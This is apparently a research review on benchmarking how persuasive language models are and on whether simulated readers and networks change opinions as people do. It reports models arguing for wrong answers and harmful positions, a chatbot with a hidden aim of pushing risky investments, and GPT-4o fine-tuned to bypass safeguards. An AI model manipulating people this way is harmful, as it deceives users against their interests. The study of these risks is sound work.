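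The gap between two persuaders can also depend on which side they argue when the audience is human. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders tried to steer quiz takers toward right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, by 3 percentage points when arguing for right answers and by 10 when arguing for wrong ones.

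Instructions matter at least as much. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models told to argue one side shifted US voters' attitudes by over 10 points more than the same models did in ordinary conversation, where they had no detectable effect.

Giving every model the same instructions can still favour one of them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a plain prompt, which only instructed the model to persuade, and an information prompt, which instructed it to rely on facts and evidence. The table shows by how many percentage points each model raised the share of participants who agreed with it.

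| | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

A study that used only one of these prompts could have ranked either model first, depending on the prompt. The estimates have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so GPT-5's lead under the plain prompt may be due to chance. But its drop under the information prompt is probably real, because GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in an earlier and larger experiment. Researchers should therefore choose several prompts in advance and report the ranking under each.

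Personas can also bias a comparison. In the simulations of *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), persuasion was generally weakest when the two agents' personas had nothing in common. Assigning personas at random could therefore give one candidate voters who are easier for it to persuade. Bao found no clear link in *ElecTwit* between winning and similarity to the voters, but 11 elections are too few to detect anything but a strong link.

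### The audience and the judge

If the same model plays both the persuader and the audience, a researcher can't tell whether the persuader is good or the audience is easy to persuade. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasion and ran them on 15 models. In three of the original tests, each model tried to persuade a copy of itself. *Belief Cascades* has the same problem, because one model played every agent in a run. The differences it reports between GPT-4o and Gemini could come from the persuaders, the audience or both.

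Using the same audience for every persuader solves this problem, but the ranking may then depend on which audience the researcher chose. Moore and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" (or "false"), followed by the proposition. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each of three simulated audiences.

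The naive persuader ranked second of six against an ordinary language model, first against a language model whose prompt listed related beliefs, and last against a program that stored beliefs as probabilities and updated them after each argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse against that program than against the other two audiences. A naive persuader is easy to add to any comparison. If it beats most of the real models, the ranking is poor evidence about the quality of their arguments.

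A model used as an annotator or judge may favour text from its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families. But the direction of the bias varies between judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave Gemma's text a win rate 3.8 points higher than other judges did, and a Llama judge favoured Llama's text by 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge marked Qwen's text down by 2.8 points.

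These studies scored general quality, so the bias may be larger or smaller for technique tags. Researchers can measure the bias by having judges from several families score the same posts. An unbiased judge may still prefer its own family's text if that text is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with separate reference judgements of quality. Choosing a judge from an outside family may not remove the bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

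### Round robins and scores

In a round robin, every model meets every other. Each pair should play at least twice with the same personas and voters, swapping candidates in between. Suppose models A and B compete for 16 votes, and one candidate, Jones, has a more popular persona than the other, Smith:

| | Votes for Jones | Votes for Smith |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Jones, B plays Smith | 10 | 6 |
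| B plays Jones, A plays Smith | 9 | 7 |

Jones wins both matches, so each model has one victory. But A averages 8.5 votes and B averages 7.5, so A leads by one vote. The Jones persona averages 9.5 votes and Smith averages 6.5, so playing Jones is worth three votes. From the first match alone, the researcher would have credited A with a four-vote lead.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. In the next example, two models separately try to persuade the same 100 audience agents. The researcher adds up the agents' movement toward the persuader's position and subtracts the movement in a control run.

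| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 40 | 20 |
| Exposures | 800 | 300 |
| Total shift per match | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Shift per post | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| Shift per exposure | 0.010 | 0.015 |

A moves the audience further over the match, while B has a larger effect per post and per reading. The score per match is useful for estimating what a campaign account could achieve if left to post freely. The score per exposure is better for comparing the writing, but it can penalise a model that posts often. If the tenth post a reader sees from the same account has less effect than the first, A's average will fall even if all its posts are equally good. Capping both models at the same number of posts avoids much of this problem.

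### How many matches a ranking needs

In Bao's same-seed elections, Gemini won four times, GPT-4.1-mini twice and Claude never. Equally matched models would produce a split like this fairly often, so the results are weak evidence for ranking the three.

Suppose each match is an independent coin flip. A given model wins all four of its matches with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. Two models can't both do this because they play each other, so the probability that one of the three does is 3/16, or about 19%. For a 4–2–0 result, the second model must also beat the third twice, which has a probability of 1/4. Each of the six possible orders therefore has a probability of 1/64, for a total of 6/64, or about 9%.

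These figures still overstate the evidence, because the matches weren't independent. All six used the same personas, and the models ran at temperature zero. If those personas happened to prefer Gemini's style, that could have helped Gemini in all four of its matches.

The ranking did not repeat in the elections with different seeds, where Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini won two each. One of Gemini's wins was in the election counted in both groups, so in the five new elections GPT-4.1-mini won two and Gemini won one.

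To find out how many matches would be enough, suppose the better model truly wins a share $p$ of them. The researcher uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference from an even contest. The approximate number of independent matches is:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Matches needed for one pair |
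|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 194 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

Distinguishing a model that wins 60% of its matches from one that wins half takes nearly 200 matches, and testing all three pairs of models separately would take almost 600. With four matches, no result could be statistically significant, since even winning all four has a two-sided p-value of 2/16, or 0.125.

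Researchers can compare models with fewer matches if they analyse the margin of victory. A table of wins counts a 9–7 vote the same as a 16–0 vote, although the second is much stronger evidence. If margins follow a normal distribution, a test of the average margin needs about 123 matches to detect a model that wins 60% of its matches. Audience stances may be even more informative.

### Willingness and ability

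A model can also rank low because it doesn't attempt to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models make the attempt, regardless of whether they succeed. The persuader received a statement to promote, and GPT-4o played a user who strongly disagreed with it. A second copy of GPT-4o classified each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, while a separate check identified refusals.

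The test had 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts to statements promoting torture or mass murder. Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics. On the most harmful ones, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 conversations, although it refused whenever a user asked for direct help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30%, and some models, such as o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost always refused.

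The evaluator's yes-or-no classifications agreed reasonably well with human judgment, matching the majority view of three labellers 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. The evaluator was much worse at grading how strongly a message tried to persuade, and Kowal and colleagues didn't use those grades in their main results. Willingness to persuade also depended on which model played the user. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o in that role, GPT-4o's refusals to persuade on the most harmful topics fell from 28% to 19%.

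Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of only three models that refused to argue for some controversial political and social positions. It also lost all four of its elections in *ElecTwit*. Reluctance may have contributed to those losses, though campaigning for an invented candidate is a milder request. *ElecTwit* reports no refusal rates, so readers can't check whether it did. Reluctance can be hard to see on a simulated platform because an agent that avoids taking sides may still post polite, balanced messages.

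If a refusal counts as a failure, a model's score is its rate of trying multiplied by its success rate when it tries. Dementaviciute and colleagues asked models to write paragraphs supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did support the claim, it convinced the audience model 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Its overall success rate should be about 0.36 × 0.91 = 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and had the median success rate when it tried would score 0.88 × 0.63 = 55% and rank well above GPT-5.6 Sol.

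Both rankings are useful. The overall score describes what a user gets from the released model, and the score on attempts is closer to what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. This is a practical concern. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to bypass its safeguards, its rate of attempts on the five kinds of harmful topic rose from 48–91% to 93–100%.

Scoring a model only on the items it attempts can mislead, because it may decline the claims that are hardest to defend. A fairer comparison uses only items that every model attempted, but this is impossible if a model refuses everything. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word, so its ability at that game is unknown, and recording it as zero would be wrong.

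Refusals explain only part of the disagreement between tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the tests' rankings of models using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation across the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and excluding direct refusals and empty replies raised it to 0.34. Among the five most advanced models, the average was 0.00. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of open argument, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation.

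Changing the simulated audience had a smaller effect in that study. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.77 on one test and 0.83 on another. But the replacement audience was another ordinary language model, whereas the audience that overturned the ranking in the study by Moore and colleagues worked quite differently.

### Rankings on people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison with human participants. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers used 707 issues, chosen to balance left and right, and randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. The effect was the difference between their final ratings and those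 of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an average gain of 1.6 points, and with a gain of 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. The gain was only 0.3 points, and may have been zero, among models that had their developers' own post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot).

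Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The August 2024 version moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as equal in scale. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points ahead, slightly more than the gain they predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. A study that reports only "GPT-4o" therefore omits the version, which can change how models rank.

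Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which reply would persuade best, then had it choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models, and raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9. For models post-trained by their developers, the gain averaged only 0.6 points.

Prompting made a similar difference. Telling the model to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic request to be persuasive. Personalising the arguments added only 0.4 points. Conditions that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but the most persuasive conditions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

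These rankings are based on conversations and may not hold when models write short public posts. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Chen, Kalla and Le ranked seven newer models on 19,145 people, using two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Only one conversation contained a refusal, so refusals hardly affected the results. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement with its position by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same on both issues, but the gaps between neighbouring models were too small to show which was more persuasive. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, Claude led GPT-5 by 2.2 points, and each estimate had a standard error of 1.4. Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is much more convincing.

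Earlier results showed the reverse. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4-based models did better than Claude 3 models after adjusting for other differences between studies, though the evidence was thin. A developer's rank in one year only weakly predicts how its next model will perform.

These human rankings are now out of date. Developers have replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with newer models. The three candidate models in *ElecTwit* are older or smaller still. Even Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the comparison published in October 2026, have successors. Later researchers will probably find the effects of prompts and post-training more useful than the order of the models.

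### The same models on agents and people

No published study appears to have ranked the same large set of models on both simulated audiences and people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes close, with parallel experiments on persuading people and other models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated it with ten newer models but tested persuasion only between models. Moore and colleagues tested five current models on simulated audiences but only GPT-5 on people.

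Models are hard to compare across separate studies. *ElecTwit* ranked a Claude model last and Chen, Kalla and Le ranked Claude first, but *ElecTwit* used the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Chen, Kalla and Le used the larger Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Of *ElecTwit*'s three candidates, only Gemini 2.5 Flash also appeared in the experiments on people, and one shared model is not enough to tell whether the two rankings agree.

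Chen, Chen and Li found that language models give more weight than people do to signs of credibility, and less to emotion. A persuader that relies on claims of expertise could therefore do better against agents than against people. In *ElecTwit*, GPT-4.1-mini made the most appeals to credibility.

Testing directly whether simulations and human experiments rank models' persuasiveness in the same order would require many models. With only four, two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 24. With 15, the rank correlation between unrelated rankings would still have a standard error of about 0.27, so only a fairly strong relationship could be distinguished from chance. The human experiments would also be expensive. If about 40% of people support a policy, detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in support between two models takes roughly 4,200 participants per model, although measuring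 opinions beforehand can reduce that number considerably.

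## Testing whether simulated readers change their minds as people do

In every simulated campaign, agents repeatedly read posts and revise their stances. If they revise them differently from people, a realistic network can't correct the error. Researchers can test this without a network by showing people and agents the same posts and comparing how their stances change.

### Matching each agent with a person

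In a paired design, each agent represents one real participant. The participant states a stance, reads some posts and states a stance again. The agent receives a description of that participant, usually including the first stance, reads the same posts and states its own stance. The researchers compare the two final stances.

Averages can hide large errors in such a comparison. In this invented example, stances run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

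| Participant | Starting stance | Participant's final stance | Agent's final stance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bill | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Carmen | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The participants and the agents both finish with an average stance of 0, so the average difference is 0. But every agent is off by one point, so the mean absolute error (MAE), which ignores the sign of each difference, is 1.

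An MAE needs a baseline for comparison, and the simplest one predicts no change for anyone. Here its errors are 0, 1, 2 and 0 points, for an MAE of 0.75, which is lower than the agents' MAE. This baseline can be hard to beat because many people keep their stance after reading a few posts.

### 391 people and their simulated counterparts

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, used a paired design with 391 people in the UK who matched the population in gender, age and ethnicity. The participants gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts as a way to decide football matches, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic.

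On each topic, a participant rated a statement from −2 to 2, read three comments from ChangeMyView, and rated the statement again. Some participants read two comments in favour and one against, some read the reverse, and the rest read three comments that were more neutral. All participants also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were. Each participant covered three topics, which gave 1,173 pairs of starting and final ratings.

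Six models then simulated every participant. The prompt contained the same comments and the participant's real starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and scores on a short personality test. The model had to return a final stance, a ranking of the comments and a reason.

Pohl and colleagues used a permutation test to look for a directional bias. Like Burmester's test, it flips the signs of matched differences, in this case at random and many times. They counted how often the resulting average was as far from 0 as the real one. Because they tested six models, they required a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083.

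| Model | Average difference (person minus agent) | p-value | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a significant directional bias, although GPT-5.2's bias would also have been significant if the researchers had tested that model alone. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest individual error, much like the agents in the invented example.

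The p-values also imply that the study measured the averages fairly precisely. For GPT-5 Mini, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.06 to 0.08, so any overall bias is small on a scale four points wide.

That holds only for this mixture of topics and comments. When Pohl and colleagues split the data by topic or by set of comments, they found differences that had cancelled out in the total. Averaging over the wording of the statements also hid differences. Half the participants saw "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" and the other half saw a statement opposing it. Participants' support fell by 0.43 under the first wording and 0.36 under the second, while the support of agents using Gemini 3 Flash fell by 0.54 and 0.05 respectively. Averaged over the two wordings, the agents moved about 0.30 and the people about 0.40, so they seem to agree reasonably well. But a persuasion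 study that tested these agents with only one wording would have found either a large effect or almost none.

All six models also produced a distribution of final stances that differed significantly from the participants'. They generally gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones, though Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were partial exceptions. The agents changed their stances more often than people did, but people who changed tended to move further. On a simulated platform, counting the agents that changed stance would therefore exaggerate a campaign's reach, and counting only outright conversions could understate its effect.

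The models did no better at identifying which comments convinced people. Pohl and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of comment pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The six models' averages ranged from −0.04 to 0.02.

Some of this failure may be because people's choices were so personal that even a good simulator might struggle to predict them. People disagreed a lot about which comments were convincing, whereas each model tended to rank the same comments highly whatever persona it had. Comparing the rankings of two people who read the same comments would give a realistic ceiling on how well a model could predict a person's ranking. Still, a campaign or a researcher couldn't have used any of these six models to pick the most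 convincing comment for a given reader.

The comments were public, so the models may have seen them in training, perhaps along with other users' reactions. Pohl and colleagues point out that this would probably make the models look more human than they are.

### Which arguments succeed

ChangeMyView posters mark the replies that changed their minds, which allows a larger test. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

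The models were right 54–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178). They agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so using several models as the audience may repeat the same mistakes instead of averaging them out.

Changing the prompt's point of view had a much larger effect than switching between most models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted about 80% of the replies. When it was asked to predict, as an observer, whether each reply would change the poster's mind, it said yes for about 20%. All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive as observers. Audience agents almost always play the reader, so a study's estimate of how easily they change their minds depends partly on that point of view.

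The evidence that models give more weight than people to credibility is broader than the evidence that they give less weight to emotion. Replies that combined credibility with reasoning and emotion made up 15% of the total, and they persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of the models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 41.7% of posters but 24.3% of the models on average. That gap comes from about 60 replies, so its size is uncertain.

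Chen and colleagues also found that people were more open to replies that brought in new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post's wording. A persuader agent trained with simulated readers could therefore learn to repeat its targets' words, which would make it less effective with people.

The forum's labels are imperfect too. A poster may never have read a reply labeled unsuccessful, or may have changed their mind only after further discussion. The models also had no information about the poster beyond the post, so some disagreement with the labels was inevitable. Burmester's *PersuaRealSim* used a judge trained on real outcomes to update stances. Such a judge avoids relying on a model's own judgment of what persuades, but the labels it is trained on have the same flaws.

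### Conforming to other people

On a social network, people learn what others think and why. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested how agents respond to this information. In an earlier experiment, participants had rated their belief in a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel on a scale from 0 to 4. They then saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and could change their own rating.

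Proma and colleagues matched 341 of these participants with agents running on 12 open models. The personas contained demographic details and personality scores. Each participant had completed three rounds, giving 1,023 cases.

The researchers measured conformity by correlating the change in an agent's rating with the gap between its initial rating and the average rating it saw. A positive correlation means that agents tended to move toward the others. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55. The difference from people was significant for eight of these models. The exception was Qwen3 4B, whose rating changes had almost no relation to the others' ratings.

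The correlation measures how consistently agents move toward the others, not how far. An agent that always closed a tenth of the gap would score 1. A person who usually ignored the others but occasionally adopted their view completely would score lower, despite some much larger shifts.

Randomness can also look like conformity on this measure. Suppose an agent ignores everyone else and gives two unrelated random ratings. If its first rating is low, the others' average will probably be higher, and so will its second rating, so the agent will seem to have moved toward the group. If the others' average never varied, this effect alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7.

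The researchers ran the models at a high temperature, 1.2, so some of the apparent conformity may have come from randomness. People's ratings contain some randomness too, and the agents could see their own first rating, which should have made their second more consistent. Having the agents rate each statement twice, without seeing anyone else's rating in between, would show how large the effect was.

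Each agent also started from a rating that the model invented, which could be far from the participant's. An agent might therefore face a group that disagreed with it when the real participant had faced a group that agreed. The agents' greater conformity fits the frequent shifts that Pohl and colleagues observed, but how much more they conform than people do is less certain than the count of 11 models suggests.

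After revising their ratings, participants and agents chose whom to follow. Agents on the nine models that could complete this task made choices similar to people's, but agents on seven of the nine chose accounts that were further from their own initial ratings, on average, than people did.

### Real starting stances and personas

Models are poor at inferring people's starting stances. Pohl and colleagues repeated their experiment without giving the models the participants' starting stances. Each model had to infer a stance from the person's demographic details, personality and familiarity with the topic, then revise it after reading the comments. All six models produced starting stances with the wrong distribution, including too few strong views. All six also showed a significant directional bias in their final stances, although five of them had passed the earlier test.

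An agent that starts with the wrong stance will usually end with the wrong stance, even if it reacts to the comments exactly as the person would. The experiment therefore shows that real starting stances are necessary for accurate final ones. It doesn't show whether an agent's final stance is wrong because it started with the wrong stance or because it responded to the comments differently from the person.

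The same problem appeared in the experiment by Proma and colleagues, where the agents' initial ratings differed significantly from people's in 10 of the 12 models. The highest correlation between the agents' ratings and their participants' was only 0.31. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, most often chose 0, the lowest rating. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have identified them as false. That would fit the drift toward the truth that Chuang and colleagues observed.

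Political personas can add stereotypes to these errors. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) compared political personas played by language models with data from people. The agents captured broad party leanings but showed less variety of opinion within each group than people do, and they reproduced ideological stereotypes. A simulated campaign could then appear to succeed with one party and fail with the other because the simulated voters on each side were too alike. Antelmi and colleagues found that giving models partisan personas made their endorsements of persuasive messages more polarised.

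When the prompt included the person's real starting stance, a longer description of the person did not consistently help. Pohl and colleagues tested this on three models by removing the demographic details, the personality scores or both. The table gives the average difference between people and agents.

| Persona | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.118 |
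| Without demographics | 0.083 | −0.003 | 0.112 |
| Without personality | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.117 |
| Without either | 0.073 | −0.005 | 0.129 |

As described earlier, a persona could improve individual predictions without changing these averages. But there is another reason to expect little benefit from personas. Among the participants, demographics and personality hardly predicted who would change their mind, apart from one difference related to employment. Starting stance, topic and familiarity with the topic mattered more.

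In some models, simulated readers' changes of mind were related to personal details that made no meaningful difference among people. For example, agreeableness predicted these changes in Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, and ethnicity and educational qualifications predicted them in GPT-5.2. A researcher could easily report such a pattern as a finding about which voters are persuadable.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on personas in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study of conversations. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask a chatbot for everyday advice. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted the second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

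The predicted shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. Adding the person's demographics and personality clearly helped only DeepSeek-V3.1. The correlations may make the predictions look better than they were. People's ratings moved up or down by nearly 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of nearly 16 points. GPT-4o's error was about 14.3 points, and the other three models' errors were between 15.3 and 16.6. Even with the real starting belief and a full transcript, most of the models were about as accurate as a prediction of no change.

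### Simulation drift

Researchers can give agents real people's stances in the first round, but in each later round the agents start from the stances they produced in the one before, so any errors carry over and build up. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. They argue that a simulation can begin with accurate data and still move into conditions where its agents no longer behave like people. Many simulations assign starting stances at random, so they have this problem from the beginning.

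Small errors in each round can add up to a large one. Suppose people would keep their stances, but each agent moves a tenth of the way to neutral in every round. On a scale where 0 is neutral, an agent that starts at 2 is at 1.8 after one round and about 0.7 after ten. If equally many agents start at 2 and −2, the average stays at 0. A researcher who checked only the average would conclude that the simulation was accurate, even though the agents had become much less divided than people would be.

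The argument is plausible, but Pohl and colleagues measured a single revision and didn't follow errors over several rounds. Their experiment with invented starting stances can't show that agents revise worse from an unrealistic start, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Drift may also level off, because the pull toward a fixed stance that Probine and colleagues and Brockers and colleagues found in agents' discussions would weaken as the agents approached that stance. The error would then stop growing, though it could still be large.

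To measure drift, researchers need people who read and respond over several rounds. They could match two sets of agents to these participants. Each agent in the first set would start every round from the participant's latest real stance, while each agent in the second would continue from its own previous stance. Drift is the second set's extra error compared with the first. Proma and colleagues used human data from three rounds but treated each round as a separate case, partly to stop one round's errors from affecting the next.

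Without such data, short simulations are the safest. Control runs without a persuader would also show some of the drift, but not errors that appear only when a persuader is active.

### Why simulated readers differ

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers have blamed language models in general for faults that may come from instruction tuning. A base model, which has had no post-training, has learned only to continue text written by many different people. Instruction tuning makes it respond more uniformly, in the manner of an assistant. Most simulations use instruction-tuned models because they are easier to instruct.

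The best evidence for this explanation comes from surveys. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics. Each model wrote free-text answers as members of groups such as Democrats or Protestants, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. The base models' answers were closer to people's in every comparison.

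The differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained ones. The post-trained models also repeated themselves much more, even at a high temperature. A population of post-trained agents would have groups that are too uniform and too far apart, much like the partisans that Al Ali and colleagues described. *SimBench* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which base models are more accurate on questions that divide people, the kind persuasion studies tend to use, and instruction-tuned models are more accurate where people mostly agree.

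The base models were better, but on one of the two measures that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, they beat a guess that gives every answer an equal share in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The researchers also did not ask anyone to revise an opinion.

The evidence on revisions gives this explanation less support. Pohl and colleagues tested the OLMo 3 models at different stages of post-training and found no general trend in how accurately they simulated participants. Perhaps post-training mainly damages a model's ability to invent varied opinions, which matters less when the researcher supplies the real starting stance. Testing base and post-trained models with both real and invented starting stances would help settle the question.

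Model size doesn't explain the errors well either. Pohl and colleagues found that within the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, larger models generally made smaller individual errors, but size wasn't consistently related to directional bias. In their main comparison, the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and better than GPT-5.2.

Pohl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the frequent small shifts occur because instruction-tuned models tend to take an action whenever a prompt mentions it as an option. An agent that has just read three comments and must report a "final stance" may treat the request as an invitation to change its stance. Chen and colleagues found that all eight models accepted fewer replies when they observed the argument than when they took part in it, which is consistent with some pressure on participants to give way. But even as participants,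 three of the eight rejected successful replies more often than they accepted unsuccessful ones, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the behavior of all the models.

Control posts on an unrelated topic can also test how readily agents change their stance regardless of what they read. If agents change their stance on basic income about as often after reading about gardening as after reading arguments about basic income, most of the changes come from the procedure. Researchers can vary the request too, for example by leaving out any mention of updating a stance.

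Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models were generally better than base models at estimating how a whole group would answer. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on these group estimates, had an average error of 0.27 on a measure of how far answers are from their correct place on the scale. The best base model's role-played answers had an error of 0.42. A researcher without survey data could therefore ask a strong model for the likely distribution of starting stances and assign stances to agents from it, instead of having each agent invent its own. This would improve the starting stances, but it would not make the agents' later changes of mind more like people's.

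### Agents built from interviews

Agents simulate people more accurately when given much more information about them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, summarise a 2024 experiment in which they interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

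The 85% figure is easy to misread because it measures the agent's accuracy relative to how consistently participants repeat their own answers. If a participant gives the same answer to 80% of the questions after two weeks, and the agent matches the participant on 68%, the score is 68/80, or 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) also points out that the result covers questionnaires and set tasks, not conversations or change over time.

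In April 2026, the researchers revised the paper originally called *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The table shows the new scores on survey questions withheld from the agents.

| Information given to the agent | Accuracy relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74% |
| Survey answers | 82% |
| Interview | 83% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% |

Interviews beat demographics by 9 points in this version, compared with about 15 in the earlier one. Survey answers did almost as well as a two-hour interview, and combining the two added little. Collecting more information of the same kind may therefore help only slightly. *InterviewSim* (2026) tries to make the method cheaper by building agents from public interviews, and checks their responses against parts of the interviews that weren't used to build them.

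These results are compatible with those of Pohl and colleagues, whose personas contained only demographics, a short personality test and one or two facts about the topic. They suggest that richer personas could supply better starting stances, especially on propositions that nobody has asked the person about. But a researcher who can ask the person can get the starting stance directly with a single question.

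The survey scores are weak evidence about persuasion, because an agent scores well by reproducing the views a person already holds. An agent could reproduce all of those views correctly and still change its mind too often after reading a campaign post. Researchers could test for this by running Pohl and colleagues' experiment on interview-based agents, with and without the real starting stances, and comparing the agents' errors with those of the no-change rule.

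## Testing whether the simulated network behaves like a real one

Even when agents' opinions change much as people's do, the simulated network can behave unlike any real platform, because the feed, the connections between agents and the order of events also affect the result. Researchers test the network as a whole by comparing its behavior with records of what people did.

| Pattern | Measure in the simulation | Real record |
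|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | Gap between the camps' stances, share of replies that stay inside a camp | Surveys, replies and follower lists |
| Cascades | Number of accounts that pass a post on, length of the chain | Repost histories |
| Turnout | Share of agents that vote | Voting records |
| Coordination | Similarity of different accounts' posts and reposts | Posts from campaigns that platforms have exposed |

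A match between a simulated network and a real one is informative only if the simulation could have produced a different result. If researchers copy each party's share of users from real data, a match on those shares shows only that the program copied them correctly. A match is also weak evidence if many different rules would produce it, as with the pattern in which a few accounts have most of the followers.

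### Two rules, one outcome

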